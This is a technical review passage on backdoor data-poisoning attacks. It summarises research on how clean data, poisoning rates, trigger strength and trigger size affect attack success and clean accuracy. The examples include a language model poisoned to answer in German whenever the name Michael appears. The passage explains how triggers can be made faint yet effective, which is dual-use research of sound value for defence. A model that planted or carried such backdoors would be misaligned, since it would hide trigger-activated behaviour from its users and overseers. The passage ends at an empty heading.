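Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor forms only with enough clean data of the right kind. They instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, a copy fine-tuned on both sets answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

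Longer training doesn't explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. A larger share of poisoned data also didn't always produce a stronger effect. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all or none of the data was poisoned.

They got a similar result with handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them "7", and tested whether the patch would also make the model classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a "7". It did for 9.8% of them. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the figure to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the extra data, so the clean images affected how far the attack spread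 to other digits but not whether it worked on the poisoned ones.

The likely reason is ambiguity. If every 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning data has a patch and the label "7", the network can attribute the label to the patch or to the shape of the digit. Clean 0s to 4s with correct labels rule out the shape. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

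$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent regularisation, which limits how much the model changes its response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76.

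$L$ can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$ however much clean data there is, so the formula also implies that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with German, that minimum was about 500. The formula can't explain why one of the two language models learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

These results qualify the finding of Souly and colleagues more than they contradict it, because the training data in that study always included clean examples to contrast with the poisoned ones. Text scraped from the web is full of ordinary documents without the trigger, and in the Llama experiments each poisoned request had a counterpart that the model was trained to refuse. However, Clarke and colleagues found that very large amounts of clean data weakened the backdoor again, once the average batch had less than one poisoned example.

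### Can a single example be enough?

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that it can, whereas earlier guarantees such as Manoj and Blum's called for a fixed but possibly large number. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies an input $x$ by a list of weights $f$ and picks a class by the sign of the total. Training minimises

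$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C\sum \max\left(0,\; 1 - y f^{\top}x\right),$$

where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The first term is regularisation, and a larger $C$ makes it weaker relative to the data. An example affects the weights only while its score $y f^{\top}x$ is no higher than 1.

The attacker adds one example $x_p$ of length $r$, pointing in a random direction, with the label $+1$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given clean example, so with high probability every cosine between them is smaller than some small number $\tau$. Suppose that training ends with the poisoned example still badly fitted, at a score below 1. The minimum is a balance of pulls from the training examples, and with $n$ clean examples of length at most $R$ it implies

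$$f^{\top}x_p \;\ge\; C r^2 - C n \tau R\, r.$$

The first term is the poisoned example's own pull, and the second is the most that all the clean examples together could pull the other way. If $r$ is large enough, the right-hand side is above 1, which contradicts the assumption. Training must therefore fit the poisoned example whenever

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right).$$

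At test time the trigger adds $B x_p$ to an input, where $B$ is the classifier's largest absolute score. This adds at least $B$ to the score, so the total can't be negative and the input gets the attacker's label.

A single poisoned example has to be large, and its size must grow roughly in proportion to the training set. For data with the dimensions of CIFAR-10 (50,000 images of 3,072 values), a 95% guarantee needs $\tau \approx 0.088$, which makes the poisoned example about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean one. No valid image is that large, because pixel values have a maximum. This is a worst case, and Peinemann and colleagues reached an ASR of 100% in experiments with far smaller examples, though they did not study whether anyone would notice them.

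The requirement almost disappears if the clean data leave some direction unused, such as a pixel that is black in every image. Then $\tau$ is effectively zero, and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, whatever the size of the training set. The attack also does not harm performance on clean data, because the optimal weights split into a part that fits the clean data and a part along the unused direction, which contributes nothing to the score of a clean input.

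The guarantee is weaker for other directions. Peinemann and colleagues show that the poisoned model's expected error on clean data is at most $1/(1 - 1/n)$ times its error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. With 50,000 examples, that factor is 1.00002. But both errors are the poisoned model's, and both would rise if one enormous example distorted the classifier, so the bound doesn't by itself show that the model is as accurate as an unpoisoned one.

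Their result for neural networks covers networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It also assumes that the layers are very wide, that the weights stay close to their random starting values, and that the attacker knows how sharply the trained network's output changes near the poisoned example. The required size again depends on the number of clean examples. The proof that clean predictions stay exactly the same applies only to linear models.

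### What "sparse" should mean, and what it costs

A sparse attack is best defined as one with few poisoned examples relative to the number the same training procedure needs to learn the backdoor. The poisoning rate still matters alongside the count, because it determines how much clean data the poison displaces and what fraction of the labels are false, either of which can lower clean accuracy.

The share and the number of poisoned examples are hard to separate on a small dataset, since 500 images are already 1% of CIFAR-10. In a large text corpus, the poisoned examples needed for a working backdoor can make up less than two millionths of the data. If the number needed stays roughly constant, a working backdoor should reduce clean accuracy less as datasets grow, provided the model can recognise the trigger.

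The few available measurements are consistent with this. Souly and colleagues trained a Pythia model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch training, then compared it with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage point to a gain of 0.6, with an average loss of 0.04. The largest loss was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the original model's published score already differed by 1.5 points from the score Souly and colleagues measured for it. A real loss of a few tenths of a point on any one benchmark could still have gone unnoticed.

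Koilakos and colleagues found that DNA models trained with and without poison had almost identical perplexity on clean sequences. Five of their six statistical comparisons detected no difference. The sixth did ($p = 0.004$), but it involved the trigger that never worked, so a successful backdoor can't have caused the difference.

In the Llama results, damage from fine-tuning itself could easily be mistaken for damage from poisoning. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison only 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data, which left the models worse at answering with a letter. They suggest that the poisoned dataset did less damage because it was more varied.

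## Does a fainter trigger lower attack success, clean accuracy or both?

A fainter trigger usually lowers attack success. It can also lower clean accuracy, but generally by less. Both losses can occur when the network has trouble distinguishing triggered inputs from clean ones. Suppose an attacker adds a faint trigger to pictures of trucks and labels them "bird". If these pictures look almost the same to the network as ordinary trucks labelled "truck", it may classify some triggered trucks correctly and some ordinary trucks as birds.

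*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on a model's error on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. There are two classes, 0 and 1, and the model estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1. The attacker picks each training example with probability $\rho$, the poisoning rate, then adds the same vector $\eta$, the trigger, to each chosen input and labels the result 0. The trigger magnitude is the Euclidean length $\|\eta\|$.

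A trigger of a given length stands out more if clean inputs vary little in its direction. Wang and colleagues measure this with a tail probability,

$$h(r) = \Pr\left[\frac{|(X-m)^{\top}\eta|}{\|\eta\|} \ge r\right],$$

where $X$ is a clean input and $m$ is the average of its class. In words, $h(r)$ is the chance that a clean input lies at least $r$ from its class average along the trigger's direction. If the two classes have different values of $h$, the bounds use the larger one.

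### The upper bounds, with an example

The first theorem by Wang and colleagues gives

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{R}{1-\rho} + C\left[\frac{h(\|\eta\|/4)}{1-\rho}\right]^{a}, \qquad \text{backdoor error} \le \frac{R}{\rho} + C\left[\frac{h(\|\eta\|/4)}{\rho}\right]^{a}.$$

Error is the average penalty for the gap between the model's probability and the right one. The right probability for triggered inputs is zero. $R$ is the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and for many learning methods it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The second term in each bound comes from overlap, and more data doesn't reduce it. The constants $C$ and $a$ depend on the penalty, and both equal 1 if the penalty is the size of the gap.

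The bounds use a quarter of the trigger's length because the proof divides the space halfway between clean and triggered inputs, then halves the distance again to allow for differences between the class averages. The bounds don't cover a trigger that points towards class 1 and is short compared with the distance between the classes.

The table below shows the overlap terms when 1% of the data is poisoned, clean inputs follow a bell curve with unit variance along the trigger, and $C$ and $a$ are both 1. The last two columns also assume that the classes are equally common, and they use a tighter expression that Wang and colleagues simplify later in their proof.

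| Trigger length | $h(\|\eta\|/4)$ | Clean term | Backdoor term | Clean term, tighter | Backdoor term, tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0455 | 0.046 | 4.6 | 0.0005 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.27 | 0.00003 | 0.0027 |
| 16 | 0.000063 | 0.00006 | 0.006 | 0.0000006 | 0.00006 |

At length 8, the theorem's backdoor bound is vacuous because an average gap between probabilities can't exceed 1. At length 16, both terms are small. The tighter expression already guarantees a fairly good attack at length 8, so the bound is vacuous there because of the simplification and doesn't imply that such a trigger would fail.

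### Why overlap harms the attack more than clean accuracy

Imagine a learner with unlimited data that always finds the correct probabilities for the poisoned training set. If a tenth of the training examples that look like a particular truck are poisoned, this ideal learner lowers its probability of "truck" for that picture by a tenth. In general, at an input $x$,

$$f_{\text{clean}}(x) - f_{\text{poisoned}}(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x) \times \text{(share of training examples at } x \text{ that are poisoned)},$$

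where the two $f$ terms are the ideal probabilities of class 1 without and with poisoning. The average of this difference over clean inputs is the clean damage from overlap. For triggered inputs, the damage is whatever probability the learner still gives to class 1. Wang and colleagues show in their proof that the two are proportional:

$$\text{backdoor damage} = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \times \text{clean damage}.$$

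Poisoned examples are heavily outnumbered, so where they overlap with clean ones, the network mostly learns the clean labels. At a 1% poisoning rate, overlap therefore harms the backdoor 99 times as much as it harms clean predictions, and at 5%, 19 times as much.

The proportion also limits the clean damage. Backdoor damage can't exceed 1, so at a 1% poisoning rate clean damage can't exceed $0.01/0.99$, or about 0.010. The theorem's figure of 0.046 at length 8 is more than four times this maximum.

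The loss of accuracy should be smaller still, because a classifier changes its answer only if the probability crosses one half. With no trigger, the poisoned examples are relabelled pictures, and the ideal probability of class 1 falls by the same fraction $\rho$ everywhere. At a 5% rate, only inputs whose original probability was between 50% and 52.6% would change class. So an ideal classifier would lose very little accuracy even with an undetectable trigger, unless a large share of inputs were borderline. An attacker who changes only labels can create more concentrated overlap, because the trigger is then a feature that ordinary images also have.

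The second theorem gives lower bounds. Let $g$ be the smallest density of clean class-1 inputs in a small region one trigger length from their average. With exponents and constants set to 1 again,

$$\text{clean error} \ge \rho g - R, \qquad \text{backdoor error} \ge (1-\rho) g - R.$$

A longer trigger reaches a region with fewer clean inputs, which lowers $g$ and therefore both bounds. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the overlap term for clean error by ten but reduces the term for backdoor error only from $0.99g$ to $0.9g$. The upper bound on clean error reflects little of this effect, since $1/(1-\rho)$ rises only from 1.01 to 1.11.

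By this theory, using fewer poisoned examples raises clean accuracy because there are fewer to confuse with clean data, but using a fainter trigger lowers it because each poisoned example is harder to distinguish from clean data.

### How faint can a working trigger be?

The answer depends on whether clean data vary in the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's clean and backdoor errors both stay within a constant multiple of an unpoisoned model's error.

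First suppose each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, with some variance in every direction. The best trigger of a given length then points in the direction of least variance. An unpoisoned model's error typically shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The overlap between clean and triggered inputs has to shrink at least as fast. Because the tail of a bell curve shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance from its center, the squared trigger length must grow in proportion to $\ln n$.

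This growth is slow. Going from 50,000 training examples to 5 million raises $\ln n$ from 10.8 to 15.4, so the trigger must be about 19% longer. The proof determines the required length only to within a factor of four. If $v$ is the variance along the trigger, a squared length of $32v\gamma\ln n$ is enough, and anything below about $2v\gamma\ln n$ is too short. A trigger below the lower bound may still work on many inputs, but its error shrinks more slowly than an unpoisoned model's.

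In the second case, the trigger points in a direction in which clean data don't vary at all. Then $h(r)$ is zero for every positive $r$, both overlap terms vanish, and a trigger of any length succeeds. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, brightening it by one level out of 255 would be invisible to a person, but no clean image would have that value. Ordinary photographs have few constant pixels, but they often vary little in some combinations of pixels, such as fine patterns that neighbouring pixels rarely form. Wang and colleagues use this to explain how a trigger can be invisible to people but distinct to a network.

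They also measured how far four attacks on CIFAR-10 moved the data relative to its normal variation. The three stealthier attacks, including WaNet, which slightly warps the image, caused larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than the plain BadNets patch. This fits the theory, although the attacks also differed in other ways.

The result for constant directions assumes a very flexible learner whose error on the poisoned mixture shrinks as quickly as an unpoisoned model's error on clean data. To respond to a trigger of length $\|\eta\|$, the model's output must fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over that distance, which requires an average slope of about $1/\|\eta\|$. A fainter trigger therefore requires a steeper slope, and regularisation that favours smoother functions can prevent the network from learning it.

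Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, tested a penalty that grew with how sharply the loss changed when the input changed, using deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Stronger penalties lowered attack success at a given poisoning rate, but they always lowered clean accuracy too. The trigger was a small L-shaped mark, so the experiment didn't test faint triggers directly.

Peinemann and colleagues also object that the definition of success allows the backdoor's error to be any constant multiple of the clean model's error. If the constant is very large, an attack could meet the definition and still work badly on any real dataset.

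### Testing the theory with points and patches

Wang and colleagues first simulated two clouds of points in a plane, with means six units apart horizontally. Each cloud had a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Each training set had 100 points, about 20% of them poisoned, and the triggers were 1, 3 or 5 units long at five angles. The model classified a new point by averaging the labels of nearby training points.

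Over 20 repeats, longer triggers gave lower error on both clean and triggered points. Backdoor error depended strongly on the trigger's angle and was lowest for vertical triggers, which moved points in the direction of least variance. Clean error varied much less with angle, but it was higher when the trigger pushed points towards class 1, which moved poisoned class-0 points closer to genuine class-1 points while keeping their label of 0. The upper bounds don't cover triggers this short in that direction, because they require a length of at least 24 there.

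They then trained ResNet image classifiers at a 5% poisoning rate, with a square patch as the trigger. The patch was two pixels wide on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, and its pixel values ranged from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the table, backdoor accuracy means attack success.

| Pixel value | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: backdoor accuracy | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: backdoor accuracy |
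|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Backdoor accuracy rises steeply with pixel value on both datasets. In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) likewise found that attack success fell as they weakened warps, blended images and image filters, and that it dropped sharply for the weakest triggers.

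Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rises, from 0.90 at pixel value 15 to 0.93 at 30. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points, so neither sampling error nor the ordinary variation between seeds that Jordan measured can explain a three-point gap. The two networks almost certainly differed in accuracy, but it's much less clear that the patch's faintness caused the difference.

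Wang and colleagues reported no unpoisoned network, repeated runs or error bars for this test, so some of the networks may have trained badly. The losses at the lowest pixel values are also too large to come from overlap alone. A network that couldn't detect the trigger, and gave clean images the attacker's label as often as that label appeared falsely in training, would lose about 5 points of clean accuracy, but clean accuracy on MNIST was 17 points lower at pixel value 1 than at 30.

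Another of their MNIST experiments fits poorly with the table. They varied the poisoning rate using a patch with a pixel value of 5. Clean accuracy was 0.98 at every rate from 1% to 50%, and fell to 0.94 only at 90%. In the table, though, clean accuracy was 0.89 with a pixel value of 3 and a poisoning rate of 5%. Either a sharp threshold between pixel values of 3 and 5 or a failed training run could explain the difference.

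In the CIFAR-10 test, the patch's pixel value also doesn't measure how much the image changed because, according to the paper, the patch replaced the original pixels. All five patches were nearly black squares, so the supposedly faintest one changed a bright corner the most. If a corner had a brightness of 128, a patch with a value of 1 would change it by 127 levels, and a patch with a value of 30 would change it by 98.

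MNIST is a fairer test because the corners of its images are black, so the pixel value does equal the size of the change. Clean images also don't vary in the direction of the corner pixels, and under the theorem for that case the attack should succeed at any brightness. But at a pixel value of 1, the backdoor worked on only 72% of triggered images. Evidently, a real network trained for a limited time can fail to learn a trigger that an ideal learner would.

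### A sweep with repeated runs

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that faint triggers reduce clean accuracy. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 training images. They poisoned 5% of the data by adding a two-by-two corner patch to airplane images and labelling them as automobiles. They tested the patch at 20 strengths, from no change to about 110 brightness levels per pixel value, and repeated the experiment on 25 random splits of the data.

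Clean accuracy rose as the training trigger became stronger. At zero strength, the poisoned images were just airplanes with the wrong label, which provided a control for the effect of false labels without a trigger. A faint trigger seems to lower clean accuracy because the network can't use it to separate the false labels from the true ones, much as in the earlier experiments where cropping may have removed small patches.

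Attack success, by contrast, rose with the strength of the training trigger, peaked and then declined. But within each sweep, Flynn and colleagues varied only the trigger in the training images. In the main sweep, they fixed the test trigger at a strength that changed each pixel value by about 37 levels, and they repeated the sweep at other test strengths.

Their theory for simpler models explains the peak. A linear classifier multiplies the strength of the trigger by a learned weight and adds the result to its score. If it needs to add 2 to the score to fit the poisoned examples, a training trigger of strength 1 requires a weight of 2, while one of strength 4 requires a weight of only 0.5. A test trigger of strength 1 would then add 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Very weak training triggers also leave a small weight, because fitting them would need a large weight that regularisation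 discourages. For a squared-error penalty and a training trigger of strength $s$, Flynn and colleagues derive

$$\text{trigger weight} \approx \frac{As}{B + Ds^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $D$ are positive and don't depend on $s$. The weight peaks at $s = \sqrt{B/D}$. At low poisoning rates $D$ is nearly proportional to the rate, so poisoning four times as many examples roughly halves the strength at which the peak occurs.

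This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who used the same trigger in training and testing. The trigger then adds its weight times $s$, which is $As^2/(B+Ds^2)$, to the score. This contribution keeps rising towards a limit as $s$ increases.

The theory also gives a reason why clean accuracy should suffer in practice when an ideal classifier would lose so little. Poisoned examples with a faint trigger reduce the weight the model puts on the real differences between the classes. Call the model's alignment with those differences $w$. Then

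$$\text{clean accuracy} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{b w^2 + \zeta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b$ describes how widely each class varies, and $\zeta$ is noise in the learned weights from having limited data. If $\zeta$ is zero, $w$ cancels out, and weaker alignment costs nothing because every score shrinks without changing sign. With noise, smaller scores are more likely to end up on the wrong side of zero.

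Flynn and colleagues calculate that this noise accounts for about 20% of the variance in scores for a linear model of the airplane and automobile images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. The problem should be smaller with much more data per input dimension. They proved these results for linear models, so the mechanism in the ResNet may differ even though the curves have similar shapes.

They also tried 20 trigger directions in the ResNet, all at the same strength. Attacks worked best in the directions where clean images varied least, as Wang and colleagues had predicted.

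### Trigger size in images, text, sound and graphs

Attackers can also make a trigger less conspicuous by shrinking it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) varied the size of triggers but not their brightness or volume. They added squares 4, 8 or 12 pixels wide to images, up to four unusual words to text, and a high-pitched tone lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds to audio.

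Larger triggers generally had higher attack success in all three domains, most clearly when there were few poisoned examples. With 25 poisoned images, trigger size often affected attack success, but with 300 or more (0.6% of the training set), dirty-label attacks reached 100% success at every size. In one text classifier, attack success rose almost linearly with the number of trigger words. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to a layer that averages over the whole text, so each added word contributes to the average.

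The table gives average clean accuracy for their dirty-label attacks. Each range covers four different numbers of poisoned examples, all at most about 2% of the training set. AG News contains news articles, IMDB film reviews, and Speech Commands short recordings of spoken words. GloVe is a set of ready-made numerical representations of words.

| Dataset | Network | Unpoisoned accuracy | Poisoned accuracy |
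|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STRIPNet | 85.09% | 85.12–85.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 89.99% | 89.74–89.94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | STRIPNet | 93.62% | 93.59–93.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-9 | 93.63% | 93.55–93.59% |
| AG News | Convolutional | 90.74% | 90.33–90.53% |
| AG News | Convolutional with GloVe | 89.78% | 89.68–89.72% |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 87.05% | 86.88–86.90% |
| IMDB | Convolutional with GloVe | 84.20% | 83.59–83.82% |
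| Speech Commands, 10 words | Convolutional | 94.82% | 94.95–95.09% |
| Speech Commands, 10 words | LSTM | 89.47% | 89.66–89.96% |
| Speech Commands, 30 words | Convolutional | 94.70% | 94.53–94.63% |
| Speech Commands, 30 words | LSTM | 90.50% | 90.63–90.86% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The largest drop, 0.61 points on IMDB with GloVe, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.72 points among the poisoned models. The other IMDB network lost 0.15 to 0.17 points, but its results varied by less than 0.1 points from run to run, so that drop may be real.

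These averages combine all the trigger sizes, so they don't directly show whether smaller triggers reduce clean accuracy more. But if size had a large effect, accuracy should vary more among the poisoned image classifiers than among the unpoisoned ones, because the poisoned ones include three trigger sizes. On CIFAR-10 it varied slightly less. STRIPNet's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.60 points without poisoning and 0.36 to 0.48 with it. So trigger size probably had little or no effect on clean accuracy at these low poisoning rates.

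Graphs, which represent data as nodes joined by links, were an exception. Koffas and colleagues used a small group of linked nodes as the trigger in AIDS, a dataset of molecules. Attack success peaked with a five-node trigger and fell for larger ones, though it stayed above 90%. Clean accuracy also dropped least with five nodes. When the model instead had to classify each node of a graph, the width of the trigger had no obvious effect on either measure.

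Some graph attacks clearly reduced clean accuracy. On the TRIANGLES dataset, where the model counts the triangles in a graph, the drops ranged from 0.50 to 5.32 points. The test set had about 15,000 graphs, so the largest drops are far beyond sampling error. The poisoning rate was 20%, much higher than in the other domains, and false labels alone might account for much of the loss. The trigger may also have interfered with the task, since it had seven nodes, compared with about 21 in the average graph, and adding or rearranging links can change the number of triangles.

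On the same dataset, an attack that adapted its trigger to each graph had an ASR of 98% to 99%, compared with 86% to 88% for a fixed trigger. It also reduced clean accuracy more on both networks. If overlap were the only factor, the more successful attack should have reduced clean accuracy less.

### Faint to people and faint to a network

People and networks can differ greatly in how easily they detect a trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 participants tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They did no better than chance, even though the researchers had told them what backdoor triggers typically look like. However, they didn't see the original version of each poisoned image, which would have made a small change easier to spot.

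A pattern spread over a whole image can be faint at every pixel but large in total. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a faint patterned trigger on CIFAR-10 at a strength of 10 levels, using only 20 poisoned images, all with their correct labels. The attack success rate averaged 93.04% and clean accuracy averaged 94.43% across all ten target classes.

A conspicuous trigger can also be hard for a network to learn. In tests on object detectors, *BadDet+* (2026) found that changing a square trigger from blue to green, red or yellow made little difference. A multi-coloured square was just as visible but noticeably reduced the clean performance of one of the two detectors, DINO. The researchers suspect that the more complex pattern had a lower effective resolution, which made it harder for the model to learn reliably without doing somewhat worse on the ordinary task.

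## Do clean-label attacks need more poison, and does that cost accuracy?

Clean-label attacks usually need far more poisoned examples than dirty-label attacks, unless the attacker alters the images or chooses them carefully. The extra poison has little measurable effect on clean accuracy until it covers most of the target class.

Attackers accept this handicap because correctly labelled poison can pass inspection. Turner and colleagues hid 100 dirty-label images in the CIFAR-10 training set, then used a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images to rank the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and several of these had obviously wrong labels. They ranked training sets containing their own clean-label poison the same way and found no poisoned image that looked mislabelled.

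### Why a correct label weakens the lesson

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to an example's label. The slope of this loss with respect to the label's score is $-(1-p)$, so each example pushes that score up with a strength of $1-p$. A truck with the trigger and the label "bird" might have $p = 0.01$ and push with a strength of 0.99. A real bird with the same trigger might have $p = 0.98$ because of its wings and beak, and push with only 0.02, about a fiftieth as much.

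Marked birds strongly affect the network early in training, when it can't yet recognise birds. But the network is also learning bird features from thousands of unmarked birds, and those features are soon enough to classify the marked birds too.

Turner and colleagues added a corner pattern to 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class (class poisoning rates of 0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% and 100%). When the images were not otherwise altered, the clean-label attack was ineffective with fewer than 300, and even with 1,250 its success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. A dirty-label attack worked with about 75 images.

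The gap is just as wide for the Blended trigger, the faint Hello Kitty picture. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added it to 1,000 randomly chosen images of the target class and got an ASR of 44%. Wu, Chen and colleagues got 56% with 50 images in their dirty-label sweep. The two studies used slightly different networks and training recipes, but this is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in the number of images.

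### Making the image's own features harder to use

If an image's features predict its label less well, $p$ stays low and training pushes the network more towards using the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore altered the target-class images in one of two ways before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to shift each picture slightly towards another class. The other made small changes that cause a separately trained network to misclassify the picture. People could still see that the label was correct.

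With the second method, 75 images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the target classes. The network fitted the poisoned images well when they had the trigger and badly when Turner and colleagues removed it, so it was relying on the trigger to classify them.

Larger changes to the image made the attack more successful but the label less believable, so Turner and colleagues limited the total change to a Euclidean norm of 300. That is about 5.4 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly over the image.

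Adding a little random noise to the images helped the attack, but adding enough to destroy their features made it ineffective. Turner and colleagues suggest that a weak link between the trigger and the label is enough to fit an image that has no useful features left. At test time, the clear features of a real truck outweigh that weak link. Misleading changes work better because they add features of another class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training as well.

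With a fainter trigger, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough, but 300 still worked. When Turner and colleagues trained with the faint trigger and tested with the full-strength one, the success rate of every attack that had exceeded 20% rose to nearly 100%. In those cases the network had learned the backdoor, but the faint trigger was too weak to override the rest of the image when testing.

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), reports results for different sizes of change to the images. Their trigger combines a change that hides the image's class from the network with an easily learned pattern that is similar in every image. The table shows their results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The unpoisoned network's accuracy was 93%.

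| Largest change to a pixel value (levels) | ASR at class rates of 6% / 10% / 20% | Clean accuracy at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% / 33% / 47% | 93% / 92% / 90% |
| 16 | 86% / 93% / 94% | 93% / 91% / 93% |
| 24 | 96% / 99% / 99% | 92% / 92% / 91% |
| 32 | 98% / 99% / 99% | 92% / 92% / 90% |

Doubling the change from 8 to 16 levels raised ASR far more than tripling the number of poisoned images did. Clean accuracy showed no clear trend as the change grew.

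The trigger worked much better with both parts than with either alone. At 16 levels and a class rate of 10%, the ASR was 22% with only the misleading change, 30% with only the easily learned pattern, and 93% with both. A fixed pattern of random noise had an ASR of 12%.

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the backdoor's error. Fitting the training data perfectly doesn't guarantee a working clean-label attack, because no training example shows the trigger on a truck with the label "bird", so they need three further conditions. The trigger must stop a normally trained network from recognising the target class, it must be similar on images of every class, and the poison's effect on the network's output must be about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on an image. Under these conditions, the main term in the bound is the training loss divided by the class poisoning rate, so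 with fewer poisoned images the network has to fit the training data more closely for the same guarantee.

Yu and colleagues also showed the poisoned network the trigger without an image behind it. With the 8-level trigger and a class rate of 6%, the network assigned 80% of these inputs to the target class, although the same trigger succeeded on only 14% of real images. They conclude that the network had learned the trigger but that the image's own features usually outweighed it. This is plausible, but the target class was airplanes, and even an unpoisoned network might label a nearly blank picture as an airplane because so many airplane photographs are mostly sky. Yu and colleagues don't report this test on an unpoisoned network.

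### A bound on clean error

Yu and colleagues also bound the error on clean inputs. If $\alpha$ is the class poisoning rate, then with high probability

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,E + O\!\left(\frac{WD\sqrt{m}}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)N}}\right).$$

$E$ is the network's error on the poisoned training set, $m$ is the number of classes, $W$ and $D$ are the network's width and depth, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance that the bound fails. When $\alpha$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor in front of $E$ rises from 4.5 to 12, so for a training error of 1%, the first term rises from 4.5% to 12%.

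The proof estimates the error on the target class and on the other classes separately, using only unpoisoned images, because those are still a fair sample of clean data. If the target class makes up a share $\eta$ of the data, about $\eta(1-\alpha)N$ of its images are unpoisoned, and the other classes have about $(1-\eta)N$ images. To allow for an unlucky sample, the proof relies on only half of each number. It also counts every training mistake against both groups. Weighting the two estimates by the size of each group gives

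$$\eta\cdot\frac{2E}{\eta(1-\alpha)} + (1-\eta)\cdot\frac{2E}{1-\eta} = \frac{2E}{1-\alpha} + 2E = \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,E.$$

So $\alpha$ affects the bound only through the number of clean target-class images that remain. The trigger matters only if it changes the training error, and the bound is the same whether or not the network has learned the backdoor. The bound describes how losing clean examples can reduce clean accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that storing a backdoor reduces it further.

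The bound is also very loose. The factor is already 4 with no poison, because of the halving and the double counting. A network that fits its training data perfectly has $E = 0$, which leaves only the second part. For a network 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, trained on CIFAR-10 without poison, the first term of that part is about 14. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for such a network unless the unstated constant is very small.

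### Did the backdoor lower accuracy, or the lost examples?

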